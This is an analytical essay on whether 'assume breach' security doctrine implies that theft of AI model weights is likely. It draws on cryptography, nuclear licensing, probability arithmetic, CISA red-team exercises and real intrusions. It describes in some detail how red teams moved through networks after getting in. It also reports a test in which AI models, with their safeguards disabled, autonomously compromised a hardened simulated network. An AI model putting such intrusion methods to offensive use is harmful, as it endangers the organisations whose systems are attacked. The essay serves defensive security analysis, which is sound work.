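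Agencies had to fund the first two years of work from their own budgets or other sources, such as a federal technology fund. Young called the strategy a starting point and wrote that the transition would "not be a quick or easy task". OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the web version of the memorandum, describes the aim as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity". An agency could therefore meet every goal on time and still fall well short of the mature system in the NSA's examples.

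The policy has outlasted the administration that introduced it. A June 2025 order refined it but kept its core requirements, according to the reseller Carahsoft's *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*.

### The NSA's wording in 2021 and 2026

In January 2026 the NSA restated the rule in a new series of guides for the US military, defence contractors and other national security users. The introductory volume, *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), repeats much of the 2021 paper, so the changes are easy to see.

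| Subject | February 2021 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "assume breach" rule | "Consciously operate and defend resources with the assumption" of an adversary's presence | "Operate and defend resources under the assumption" of an adversary's presence |
| Default response | "Deny by default" | "Plan for deny-by-default" |
| Requests and traffic | Assume that they "may be malicious" | "Continuously verify and validate" them |
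| Perimeter defences | "unable to meet the cybersecurity needs" | Zero trust "augments" them |
| Likelihood of a breach | "inevitable or has likely already occurred" | No equivalent statement |

The rule hardly changed between the 2021 paper and the 2026 primer. Both tell defenders to act as though an adversary "already has presence within the environment", and to log and monitor activity for signs of one. Elsewhere the primer's wording is less dramatic, and it often replaces the paper's calls for suspicion with tasks, such as verifying each request.

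The word "inevitable" no longer appears in the primer's account of zero trust. The nearest equivalent is that the zero-trust mindset assumes all traffic, users, devices and infrastructure "may be compromised". The 2021 paper contained similar statements of possibility alongside its stronger claim.

The NSA gave defenders almost exactly the same instruction in 2021 and 2026, but in 2026 it did not tell them how likely a breach was. The rule can therefore stand without the forecast that breaches are inevitable. The omission should not be read as a retraction, because the NSA does not explain it and the primer lists the 2021 paper among the references that practitioners should know. The agency may still believe the forecast and have seen no need to repeat it in a technical manual.

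### What the authors claim and concede

The NSA claimed in 2021 that zero trust should prevent, detect and contain intrusions "significantly faster and more effectively" than older designs. The claim applies to systems that an organisation has "properly and fully implemented", and the agency listed several reasons why many would not get that far:

- Leaders may refuse to spend enough, both to build the system and to keep it going.
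- Administrators may lack the expertise or the commitment, and users may find ways around the rules.
- The system has to make and record access decisions continuously, which requires more computing infrastructure than a single check at login.
- Defenders may grow tired of refusing requests by default and "always assuming a breach is occurring". If they relax, the NSA warned, the benefits could shrink sharply or disappear.

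People get tired of assuming a breach partly because they have to keep acting on the assumption through long periods when they see no sign of an attacker. That fatigue would make little sense if the assumption simply described most defenders' working days. Rose and colleagues describe a similar problem among ordinary users, who may face so many security checks that their work suffers.

Partial adoption is the most serious of the concessions for a company with one very valuable asset. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust and perimeter security side by side for an indefinite period, moving one business process at a time. They suggested starting with a low-risk process so that early mistakes would not disrupt the whole organisation, which is sensible but could leave the most important systems until late. They also thought that attackers might target the processes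 that had not yet moved and use them to get into those that had. An AI company could truthfully say that it had adopted zero trust while its weights could still be reached through an older system.

The full transition can take a long time. The US military's plan contains 152 activities, which the NSA's 2026 guides organise into five phases. The NSA has so far written guidance for the first three phases, which cover 91 activities and reach what the plan calls the target level. It writes in one place that guides for the two advanced phases "may be developed at a later time", and in another that future guides will cover them. None of the guidance in the series is mandatory.

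Rose and colleagues sometimes claimed more than their own analysis supported. In one passage they wrote that zero trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally throughout the network". Elsewhere they wrote that it aims to "minimize or prevent" such movement, which fits better with their warnings about compromised policy administrators and half-finished transitions. They also raised a problem with automated tools, including AI agents, that help run a zero-trust system. These tools may log in with weaker credentials than a human administrator would need, and an attacker might trick them into granting access.

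In 2020 there was little evidence of how well zero trust contained intruders. Rose and colleagues surveyed the products on sale and concluded that the market was "not mature enough for widespread adoption". No single product supplied all the necessary parts. They expected zero trust to improve on perimeter security, but wrote that measures of success still had to be developed. Their open research questions included what a successful compromise would look like in an organisation that had adopted zero trust.

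## What follows from a design assumption, and what does not

The official guidance is to design as if an attacker is present, but it mostly gives no estimate of how often one is. Engineers in other fields have worked from similar assumptions for more than a century, and some also recorded how likely they thought the assumed event was. Their records help test the step from line 1 of the argument (experts tell defenders to assume breach) to line 2 (experts expect breach). If the events assumed in design were always likely, that step would be reasonable even where nobody had stated a probability.

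### Kerckhoffs and Shannon: the enemy has the system

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The system is the general method of disguising a message, and the key is the particular setting the sender and receiver have agreed on. An army that follows Kerckhoffs can lose its cipher manual and still keep its messages secret, as long as the enemy lacks the key. The requirement applies even if the enemy will never see the manual.

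In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon built a theory of ciphers on the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He expected readers to object that an enemy often does not know which system a message uses. He answered that this uncertainty can be treated as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three ciphers the sender chose, the choice is one more unknown to work out. He also defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because anyone who uses a system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

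Shannon's phrase "in the long run realistic" is a forecast, so some design assumptions do include one. But his forecast has no date, and it covers only the method, not the key, which in his model travels by a route that the enemy supposedly cannot intercept, such as a messenger.

If the enemy knows the system, whether the message stays secret depends on the cipher. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, allows about 4 × 10²⁶ different keys, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave essentially one solution. He also proved that perfect secrecy is possible if there are as many keys as there are possible messages, in which case an enemy who intercepts the text learns nothing about its content.

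For an AI company that assumes breach, the network corresponds to Kerckhoffs's system and the weights to the key. The comparison understates the harm of theft, because a sender who loses a key can protect later messages with a new one, whereas training new weights doesn't stop a thief from using the stolen ones.

### Dolev and Yao: the enemy controls the network

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), Needham and Schroeder designed protocols for computers to prove their identities to each other. They assumed an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and copy, alter, replay or forge messages. They admitted that this "may seem an extreme view" but called it "the only safe one" for designing such protocols. They did not estimate how many networks had such an intruder. They also assumed each party had a secure computer, which a defender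 who assumes breach cannot take for granted.

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) modeled this kind of intruder mathematically. Their "saboteur" can obtain any message that crosses the network, and is also a legitimate user who can start conversations and receive them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it. The saboteur cannot break this encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or obtain anyone else's private key.

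One of their examples is a protocol with two steps:

1. Alice encrypts a message for Bob and sends it with her name on the outside.
2. Bob decrypts it, encrypts it again for the person named on the outside, and sends it back as confirmation.

The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob then returns the message encrypted for the saboteur, who reads it. In a second version of the protocol, Alice encrypts her name along with the message, so the saboteur cannot change her name. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure against anything the saboteur in their model can do.

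The saboteur has the same control over the network in both versions. Someone who knew only that the designers had assumed a hostile network could not tell whether the saboteur would get the message. Similarly, someone who knows only that an AI company assumes breach cannot tell whether an intruder would get the weights, because that depends on the defenses between the intruder and the file.

Dolev and Yao are also clear that they are not predicting attacks. Some of the saboteur's moves require waiting for one user to contact another, which "may or may not happen". They call their definition of security conservative because it covers the worst case.

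### Nuclear licensing: an accident that nobody expects

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor designers to plan for accidents in which the water that cools the core escapes. These have long included a sudden and complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published in 2008, describes this break as "widely recognized as an extremely unlikely event".

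Another of the agency's assumptions is closer to "assume breach". To test the containment building and other safety systems, applicants must analyze an accident in which the core loses its cooling and largely melts, even though the plant has equipment to prevent this. They suppose that the containment leaks no more than its design allows, and they calculate how much radiation would reach people outside. The NRC's *Alternative Radiological Source Terms for Evaluating Design Basis Accidents at Nuclear Power* (2023) explains that such accidents "are not intended to be actual event sequences" and serve as "surrogates" for testing safety features. The draft revision (2026) repeats the sentence.

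The NRC needed a separate study to estimate how often pipes would break. It recruited twelve experts, trained them in estimating probabilities and interviewed each one for a day. For each quantity, each expert gave a value that the truth was equally likely to be above or below, a lower bound with a 5% chance of being too high, and an upper bound with a 5% chance of being too low.

*Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's average estimate for the largest class of break was about once in 34 million years of operation for a pressurised-water reactor (2.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year) and about once in 160 million years for a boiling-water reactor (6.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year). With twenty more years of operating records, Sallaberry and colleagues lowered the estimates for the larger classes of break by at least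 a factor of ten.

Shannon expected his assumption to come true eventually, while the NRC assumed an event that its own experts thought would almost never happen. An event assumed for design purposes can therefore have nearly any probability, so line 2 does not follow from line 1. Line 2 needs other support, such as the experts' own forecasts of entry.

Probability has some influence on which assumptions engineers keep. The NRC commissioned its study because it was considering whether to let plants design for a smaller break, given how rare large ones were. Preparing for an event costs money, and it stops being worthwhile if the event is improbable enough.

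### The probability at which containment pays

Saylor Academy's *Key Concepts of Cryptography* says there is no point "putting a $100 lock on a $1 item". A company can use the same reasoning to work out how likely a breach has to be before it should prepare for one.

Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million, and containment costs $2 million and would halve the loss. If the chance of a breach is *p*, the company's expected cost is *p* × $100 million without containment and $2 million plus *p* × $50 million with it. These are equal when *p* is 4%, so containment is worth buying at any higher probability. In general, the threshold is the cost of containment divided by the amount it would save in a breach.

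Suppose containment costs $2 million and would reduce the loss from a breach by $50 million. A company should then buy it whether it puts the chance of a breach at 5% or 95%, although the expected gain is $0.5 million in the first case and $45.5 million in the second. Someone who sees only the purchase can infer that the company puts the chance above 4%, if it reasoned this way, but can't tell whether its estimate is 5% or 95%.

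The threshold falls as the asset becomes more valuable. If a breach would cost $1 billion and $2 million of containment still halved the loss, the threshold would be 0.4%. A company that could not survive the loss might reasonably pay for containment at an even lower probability. The weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable files any company holds, so an AI company could have good reason to assume breach even if it thought a breach very unlikely. Weak containment raises the threshold. If containment cut the $100 million loss by only a tenth, the chance of a breach would have to exceed 20% to justify spending the $2 million.

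### From some intruder somewhere to this asset

Line 3 does not follow from line 2 alone, even if everyone agrees that attackers often get in. One reason is that a breach somewhere can be almost certain while a breach at any particular company is unlikely. If each of 100 companies has an independent 5% chance of a breach this year, the chance of at least one breach among them is 99.4%.

Records of nuclear pipes show that early failures can be far more common than serious ones. Sallaberry and colleagues collected cases from the United States and abroad between 1970 and 2024. In pipes more than six inches across, operators had found 1,422 cracks, leaks and other defects that needed repair. None of these pipes had suffered a major structural failure, which they define as a leak of at least 100 gallons a minute. The rate of small defects alone can't predict how often a large break will happen,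 so they multiply it by the chance that a defect develops into a break.

The chance of weight theft likewise depends on the chance that an attacker gains a foothold and the chance that an attacker with a foothold goes on to copy the file. The second is almost certainly much higher than the equivalent chance for pipes, because attackers, unlike cracks, can look for the weakest route and try another if the first one fails.

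In a hypothetical attack on an AI company, a foreign state has a 0.95 chance of gaining a foothold. It then has to reach a server that holds the weights, gain the ability to read them, and send them out without being stopped. If it has a 0.3 chance of passing each of these three stages, given that it has passed all the earlier ones, the chance of theft is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 2.6%.

| Chance of passing each later stage | Chance of theft if the foothold has a 0.95 chance | Chance of theft if the foothold is certain |
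|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| 0.9 | 69.3% | 72.9% |

Taking "assume breach" literally means setting the chance of a foothold to 1, which moves the answer from the middle column to the right-hand one. In every row this change is small compared with the very large differences between rows. For theft to be more likely than not, the state would need about a 0.81 chance of success at each later stage. Estimates of those chances have to come from tests and real intrusions, because "assume breach" does not supply them.

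### What the experts' adoption of the rule is worth as evidence

A defender of the forecast could reply that the nuclear comparison is unfair. The NRC assumed a pipe break that the evidence suggested would almost never happen, whereas security experts came to assume breach because they had seen breaches. Microsoft says it adopted the strategy after watching many other organisations suffer them. If experts adopted the rule because of evidence, the fact that they adopted it is some evidence for the forecast.

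Experts' adoption of "assume breach" is evidence that breaches are common, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely experts would be to adopt the rule if breaches were uncommon. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If breaches are common, an expert has a 95% chance of recommending the rule. If they are uncommon, the chance is still 80%, because containment costs little compared with the possible loss. Learning that an expert recommends the rule should then raise this person's probability that breaches are common from 50% to only 54%. If experts had just a 20% chance of recommending it when breaches are uncommon, the probability should rise to 83%.

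The cost threshold suggests that the first case is closer to the truth for valuable assets. Adoption by US federal agencies also adds little independent evidence, because they moved to zero trust on White House orders. Still, the experts' explicit statements that attackers get in are much stronger evidence than their adoption of the rule, and together they justify a high probability that attackers gain a foothold, which the invented example already assumes.

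Adoption is also evidence about the later stages. Experts who thought that intruders rarely reached anything valuable would have little reason to pay for containment, so its popularity suggests that intruders in ordinary networks reach valuable things fairly often. Many of the NRC's experts reasoned similarly when they treated the number of cracks and leaks as a good guide to the risk of a break. But experts who recommend containment must also expect it to stop some intruders. Their advice therefore supports believing both that the risk of theft is substantial without containment and that containment reduces it.

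"Assume breach" includes no probability, so it can hardly settle how likely the theft of AI model weights is. The NRC's panel gave numerical estimates after training and long interviews, and the uncertainty around some of its group estimates still spanned as much as three orders of magnitude. The staff also widened the ranges of the most confident members, because experts tend to be overconfident.

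### Correlated stages and repeated attempts

Another reply is that an attacker good enough to pass one difficult stage is probably good at the next one too, and multiplying average success rates does not account for this.

Suppose that one attacker in ten is highly capable and has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the three later stages, while the rest have a 0.2 chance. The capable attackers pass all three stages 72.9% of the time and the others 0.8% of the time, so an attacker picked at random passes all three 8.0% of the time. Cubing the average chance at each stage, 0.27, gives only 2.0%, a quarter of the true figure.

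The reason is that each stage filters out weak attackers. Capable attackers make up a tenth of the total at the start, a third of those who pass the first stage, and 69% of those who pass the second. The chance of success therefore rises from 27% at the first stage to 43% at the second and 68% at the third. Multiplying these three figures gives the correct 8.0%.

Defenders can create the same effect by accident. If they don't use something like Microsoft's tier model, an attacker who steals one administrator's credentials may pass two stages at once.

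At 8.0%, theft is still unlikely for an attacker picked at random, but line 3 is about a determined state. If the state is known to be one of the capable attackers, its chance is 73% once it has a foothold, and an average that includes weaker attackers doesn't apply. This is the best purely probabilistic argument for the forecast, but it requires evidence that the state would succeed about nine times in ten at each stage against this company's weights servers. A record of breaking into ordinary corporate networks doesn't establish that.

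A determined state can also keep trying, and line 3 sets no deadline. If each attempt had an independent 2.6% chance of success, the state would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 50% chance in 27. A state that is unlikely to succeed this year could therefore have a good chance over a decade if it keeps trying.

But repeated attempts are correlated too, and this lowers the total chance of success. If the first attempt fails because the weights server has no usable route to the internet, the next will probably fail for the same reason. In the example with two kinds of attacker, ten independent attempts at 8.0% each would succeed at least once 57% of the time. But an attacker who is weak on the first attempt is still weak on the tenth, so an attacker picked at random who already has a foothold has only a 17% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Nearly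 all the capable attackers succeed within those ten attempts, while most of the others still fail.

Real attackers may learn from failure, which would raise these figures, and defenders who notice an attempt may close the route it used, which would lower them. Attackers' persistence supports the claim that some state will eventually copy some frontier model much more strongly than it supports the claim that a particular state will copy this year's best one.

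### Why assuming a breach does not make the asset safe

Assuming breach also doesn't mean that the company's weights are safe. Suppose that containment reduces the state's chance of success at each later stage from 0.9 to 0.7. The chance of theft then falls from 69% to 33%. Containment was probably well worth the money, but the company still has a one-in-three chance of losing the weights.

Extra protection can even make a protocol less secure. Dolev and Yao describe a third version of their protocol, which adds another layer of encryption to the secure version, and show that a saboteur can break it. The saboteur records Bob's reply to Alice and then starts two new conversations with her. Alice follows the protocol's rules and so removes the layers of encryption for the saboteur one by one. Needham and Schroeder took an extreme view of the intruder, but other researchers later found that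 an intruder could use one of their protocols to impersonate one user to another.

Planning for a severe event can also draw attention away from a more ordinary one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for over two hours. Operators believed the valve had closed, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission on the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to smaller losses of cooling water like this one. Commission member Thomas Pigford agreed in his *Supplemental View* that small breaks needed more analysis and planning, but pointed out that people had already analysed and predicted this type of accident.

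An AI company could make the same mistake about disloyal employees. Everyone there may know that an engineer with permission to copy the weights could steal them, while the company spends most of its security budget on stopping outsiders from moving through the network.

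## Red-team exercises: how far attackers get after entry

Red-team exercises are good evidence about the stages after entry because the attackers can record every step, including the ones that failed, whereas victims of real intrusions usually have to reconstruct events from the traces that remain. Some of the most detailed public accounts come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as water and power systems. CISA's red team attacks other organisations, unlike Microsoft's internal red team.

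### Two servers that a red team failed to reach

In 2022 a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States asked CISA to test its security. CISA (2023) reports that a few trusted insiders set the goal of gaining access to two specialised servers among the organisation's "sensitive business systems". The exercise lasted three months.

The team started with no access. It found no easy way in through any of the organisation's three million-plus internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. Two of the first seven people it targeted opened the malicious file, and a later round of emails caught a third person. The team then took over a domain controller, moved between several sites and gained full control of three workstations whose users worked with the target servers.

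The team reached neither server. It had a plan for one that CISA considered viable, but it ran out of time. The other required a second proof of identity at login, which the team could not supply. CISA thought the team could eventually have reached any machine open to the users it had compromised, so a few more weeks might have changed the result.

An intruder can therefore control much of a network and still not have the target asset. CISA gave the organisation some of the credit for this, because it kept the sensitive servers on separate networks and put local firewalls on the workstations of those servers' administrators. But delaying an intruder helps only if somebody uses the time to find them. Walton's race between red and blue teams at Microsoft was based on that assumption, but the defenders in this exercise never noticed the red team.

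The team then tried to get caught by carrying out 13 conspicuous actions. Ten drew no reaction, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA nevertheless described the organisation's security as mature.

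### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA can test federal agencies without warning them, in exercises it calls SILENTSHIELD assessments. In early 2023 it began one against a large civilian agency. According to CISA (2024), the red team imitated a hostile state for about five months, aiming to take over the agency's network and find routes from there to other organisations. It then spent three months working openly with the defenders.

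The team first got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched. From there it took control of a whole group of servers running the Solaris operating system, some of them sensitive, but it lacked the credentials to cross into the agency's main Windows network. So it sent phishing emails to staff on that network, and one person fell for one. Once inside, the team found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. The passwords for two of the accounts had not been changed in more than eight years.

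The barrier between the two networks worked, but it made little difference because the team could go around it. With the stolen passwords, the team took over the Windows network and confirmed that it could reach several of the agency's "high value assets". CISA found no noticeable extra protection on any of these servers. The agency had separated its administrators by role, much as Microsoft's tier model recommends, but it let its most powerful administrators share some machines with server administrators, and the team used one of those machines to reach the top tier. The team also got into a computer at another federal organisation through a network that both organisations trusted.

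The agency's security team learned of the intrusion from CISA. Security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but the staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange behaviour without telling the security team.

The defenders also missed 8 gigabytes of traffic that a faulty red-team tool generated in one afternoon. At that rate, copying two terabytes of model weights would take 250 afternoons, or about eight months. Missing 8 gigabytes doesn't mean that defenders would miss two terabytes in a weekend, but a thief who copied the weights slowly might escape the notice of a security team like this one.

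This exercise is better evidence of what happens to an organisation without much containment than of how well zero trust works once in place. Most machines on the agency's network could connect to almost any other, and federal agencies still had more than a year to meet the White House's zero-trust goals.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports a similar result at another critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for a test. The red team compromised a domain controller and a dashboard for industrial equipment, according to CISA's November announcement (2024).

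### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published an advisory on a red-team exercise that was closer to a controlled experiment. Its team had attacked two organisations at the same time with almost identical methods, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities. One organisation provided government services and the other ran a water and wastewater system. Both had told the team which of their systems were most sensitive.

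The government body never responded. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the real alarms were lost among thousands of false ones. The red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

The water utility did far better. Its staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the three affected machines from the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, presents this as a pass, and the utility did pass as a test of its response to an ordinary foothold.

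eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the exercise then continued "under assume-breach conditions". In red-teaming, this usually means that the organisation gives the testers a working foothold so that they can examine the systems beyond it. The team now found routes through the utility's accounts and cloud settings. It eventually achieved "full domain compromise" and reached sensitive business systems at both organisations, according to the CISA advisory quoted in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

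In this exercise, "assume breach" was an experimental condition that set the chance of a foothold to 1 so that the team could measure the later stages separately. It didn't require anyone to believe that the utility's defenders would have let a real attacker in, and they had just stopped the only attempt they faced. But the result is worrying for a defender who expects many attempts, because a single missed alert could have given an attacker access to the utility's most sensitive systems. The weaknesses were also ordinary. eWeek notes that CISA identified no zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and capable states often have a supply of them.

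CISA's red teams took over the Windows network at all five organisations and reached especially sensitive systems at four. Even if these five were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the four-in-five rate would run from about 28% to 99%. The sample is probably not random, because CISA publishes these accounts to teach lessons and uneventful tests offer fewer. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that intruders in ordinary corporate networks seldom get near anything important.

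For the theft of weights, these results are mainly evidence about reaching the right server, one of the three later stages in the earlier example. They provide much less evidence about whether the team could have read a specially protected file there or sent terabytes of data out unnoticed.

### AI models against a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has begun using the models as attackers. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

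The range is a much harder target than the federal agency's network. AISI spent five months on it and worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for powerful administrators among the range's protections. The office, management and research networks each had separate domain controllers. AISI planted no weaknesses for the models to find.

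Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research network, and it received no human help.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that one successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small and weakly defended company, did so only in April.

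AISI had made the task easier. It switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. It also disabled some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. Finally, it misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The router mistake let the models skip part of the intended route, so the result overstates how well they would have done against the network as designed. But AISI had expert help, a small network and five months to get it right. An AI company's network is much larger, changes all the time as staff work on it, and probably contains mistakes too.

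The absence of defenders matters more. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. The water utility's staff needed at most 20 minutes to isolate a compromised machine, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. Defenders that fast would have had many chances to interrupt it, though the government body's defenders would probably have made no difference.

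Zero Energy required little evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and independent testing suggests that active defenders could have been a serious obstacle. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI evaluation company Irregular, gives the older of the two successful models 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws. The same model scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

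Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations set different standards for "hardened". OpenAI also uses the term in its own risk rating, which classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. A weight store could be even better defended than those targets, so the rating alone doesn't establish whether such a model could steal the weights.

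The low cost may be the most important result for the theft of weights. At $168 a run, money would hardly limit how often a state could try, and an AI company would face something closer to constant testing of its network.

### How the conditions of an exercise bias the result

Several limits make red teams look less capable than a determined state:

- **Time.** The infrastructure operator's two servers escaped partly because the exercise ended. A state can wait for years.
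- **Law.** A red team can deceive employees in agreed ways, but it can't blackmail them or threaten their families. An intelligence service might do either to an engineer who can copy the weights.
- **Courtesy to the victim.** CISA's team told its contacts at the federal agency about the unpatched server soon after using it, and it deliberately left the system logs in place for the defenders to study. Spies would have kept quiet and might have deleted the logs.
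- **Methods and money.** The team at the federal agency relied on known techniques. AISI likewise says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Other conditions make theft look easier than it would be. The most important is how well the target is protected. The federal agency gave its most important servers no visible extra protection, but a company that takes weight theft seriously can keep the weights on a few machines with very few users and a narrow connection to the outside. Only one of CISA's five organisations protected its target servers in a similar way, and it was the only one where the team failed. One case is weak evidence, but it fits what supporters of containment would expect.

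Success in these exercises also required less than stealing model weights would. CISA's teams generally succeeded by gaining access to a system, and the AI models by recovering an administrator's credentials. A thief would still have to read the weights file and move it off the premises. CISA's mock exfiltration test involved a gigabyte, about one two-thousandth of what a thief might need to take from an AI company.

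The selection of defenders could bias the results in either direction. An organisation that invites CISA to attack it probably takes security more seriously than most, in which case CISA's teams would have an even easier time elsewhere. Or it may have asked because it already suspected a problem. The federal agency did not choose to be tested, and its defenders performed about as badly as the worst of the volunteers.

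In a more direct test, a red team would try to copy a dummy file the size of a frontier model from an AI company's real weight servers, with the usual defenders on duty and unaware of the exercise. Even if the team failed, the company would learn which barrier stopped it and whether anyone noticed the attempt.

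## Real intrusions: what was entered and what was lost

Public accounts of intrusions come from victims, investigators and unnamed insiders, who may not know the whole story or may prefer not to tell it. Five cases are still documented well enough to examine who got in, what they wanted, what they got and what they apparently failed to get.

| Victim and date | Intruder | Apparent aim | Obtained | Apparently not obtained | Who gave the account |
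|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020, through SolarWinds software | Russian state | Espionage | A look at some source code | The ability to change the code | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2023 (Storm-0558) | Group tied to China | Officials' email | A signing key and mail from 22 organisations | Unresolved | Microsoft, its customers and a government review board |
| Microsoft, from November 2023 (Midnight Blizzard) | Russian foreign intelligence | Executives' email, then wider access | Email and some source code | Unclear | Microsoft |
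| Cloudflare, November 2023 | Probably a state | Lasting access to its global network | Internal documents, possibly 76 code repositories | The network and customer data | Cloudflare and an outside investigator |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Reportedly a private individual | Unknown | Design details from a staff forum | The systems that hold its models | Two unnamed people |

### A stolen signing key

Storm-0558's intrusion is the best evidence here for the view that a determined state gets what it wants. The group obtained one of the signing keys that Microsoft used to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone with such a key can make tokens and log in as other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, calls these keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

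In May and June 2023 the group used the key to get into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Several mistakes at Microsoft made this possible. The company created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. Then, after a major outage linked to the manual process for replacing such keys, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alert to warn staff about the age of active keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open nearly any business or government mailbox too.

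Microsoft adopted "assume breach" in 2009 but still lost one of its most valuable secrets. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. But Microsoft, despite its wealth and experience, had left the necessary work undone for years, and an AI developer could do the same.

Nobody has established how or when the key left Microsoft. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to a quantum computer able to break encryption. In a September 2023 post, it named a crash dump, a file that Windows saves when a system fails, as the most probable source. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, told the Board so in November, and corrected the post the following March. Microsoft also found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, although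 somebody had obtained the key. A report of "no evidence" of a theft can mean either that none happened or that the victim's logs could not have recorded it.

The group seems to have pursued this kind of target for longer than any red team would. In 2021 it searched internal Microsoft documents, apparently for information about identity systems. Google linked at least one entity associated with the group to the attackers who broke into Google in 2009. Those attackers had studied where companies keep the keys for their login systems.

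A signing key is tiny, so anyone who can read it can send it out in an instant, whereas model weights take hours or days. Microsoft could also cancel the key, and when it did, the group almost immediately went back to phishing. But the theft of weights would be harder to notice, because a thief could run them on their own computers without the developer seeing them used. Microsoft learned of the key theft because the group used the key against Microsoft's own customers. One of them, the State Department, had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert, and its staff investigated even though the alert had given false alarms before.

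### Microsoft's source code

In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. Around 18,000 organisations, including Microsoft, installed the updates, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft reveals that Russian attackers accessed some of its source code*. The attackers then viewed source code for Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, its device-management service Intune and its email product Exchange. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Affirms Solorigate Attackers Saw Azure, Intune and Exchange Source Code* (2021) quotes Microsoft as saying they saw "only a few individual files". Microsoft (2021) found no evidence that they had modified any code.

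Microsoft said that this did not increase its security risk, because its threat model already assumed that attackers had some knowledge of the code. It also keeps passwords out of source code, so someone reading the code should find nothing that gives access to a system. Kerckhoffs gave much the same advice about ciphers. Microsoft's response is a good example of "assume breach" as a design rule, because the company had prepared so that losing the secrecy of the code would do limited harm.

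An AI developer can do the same for the software around a model, but hardly for the weights.

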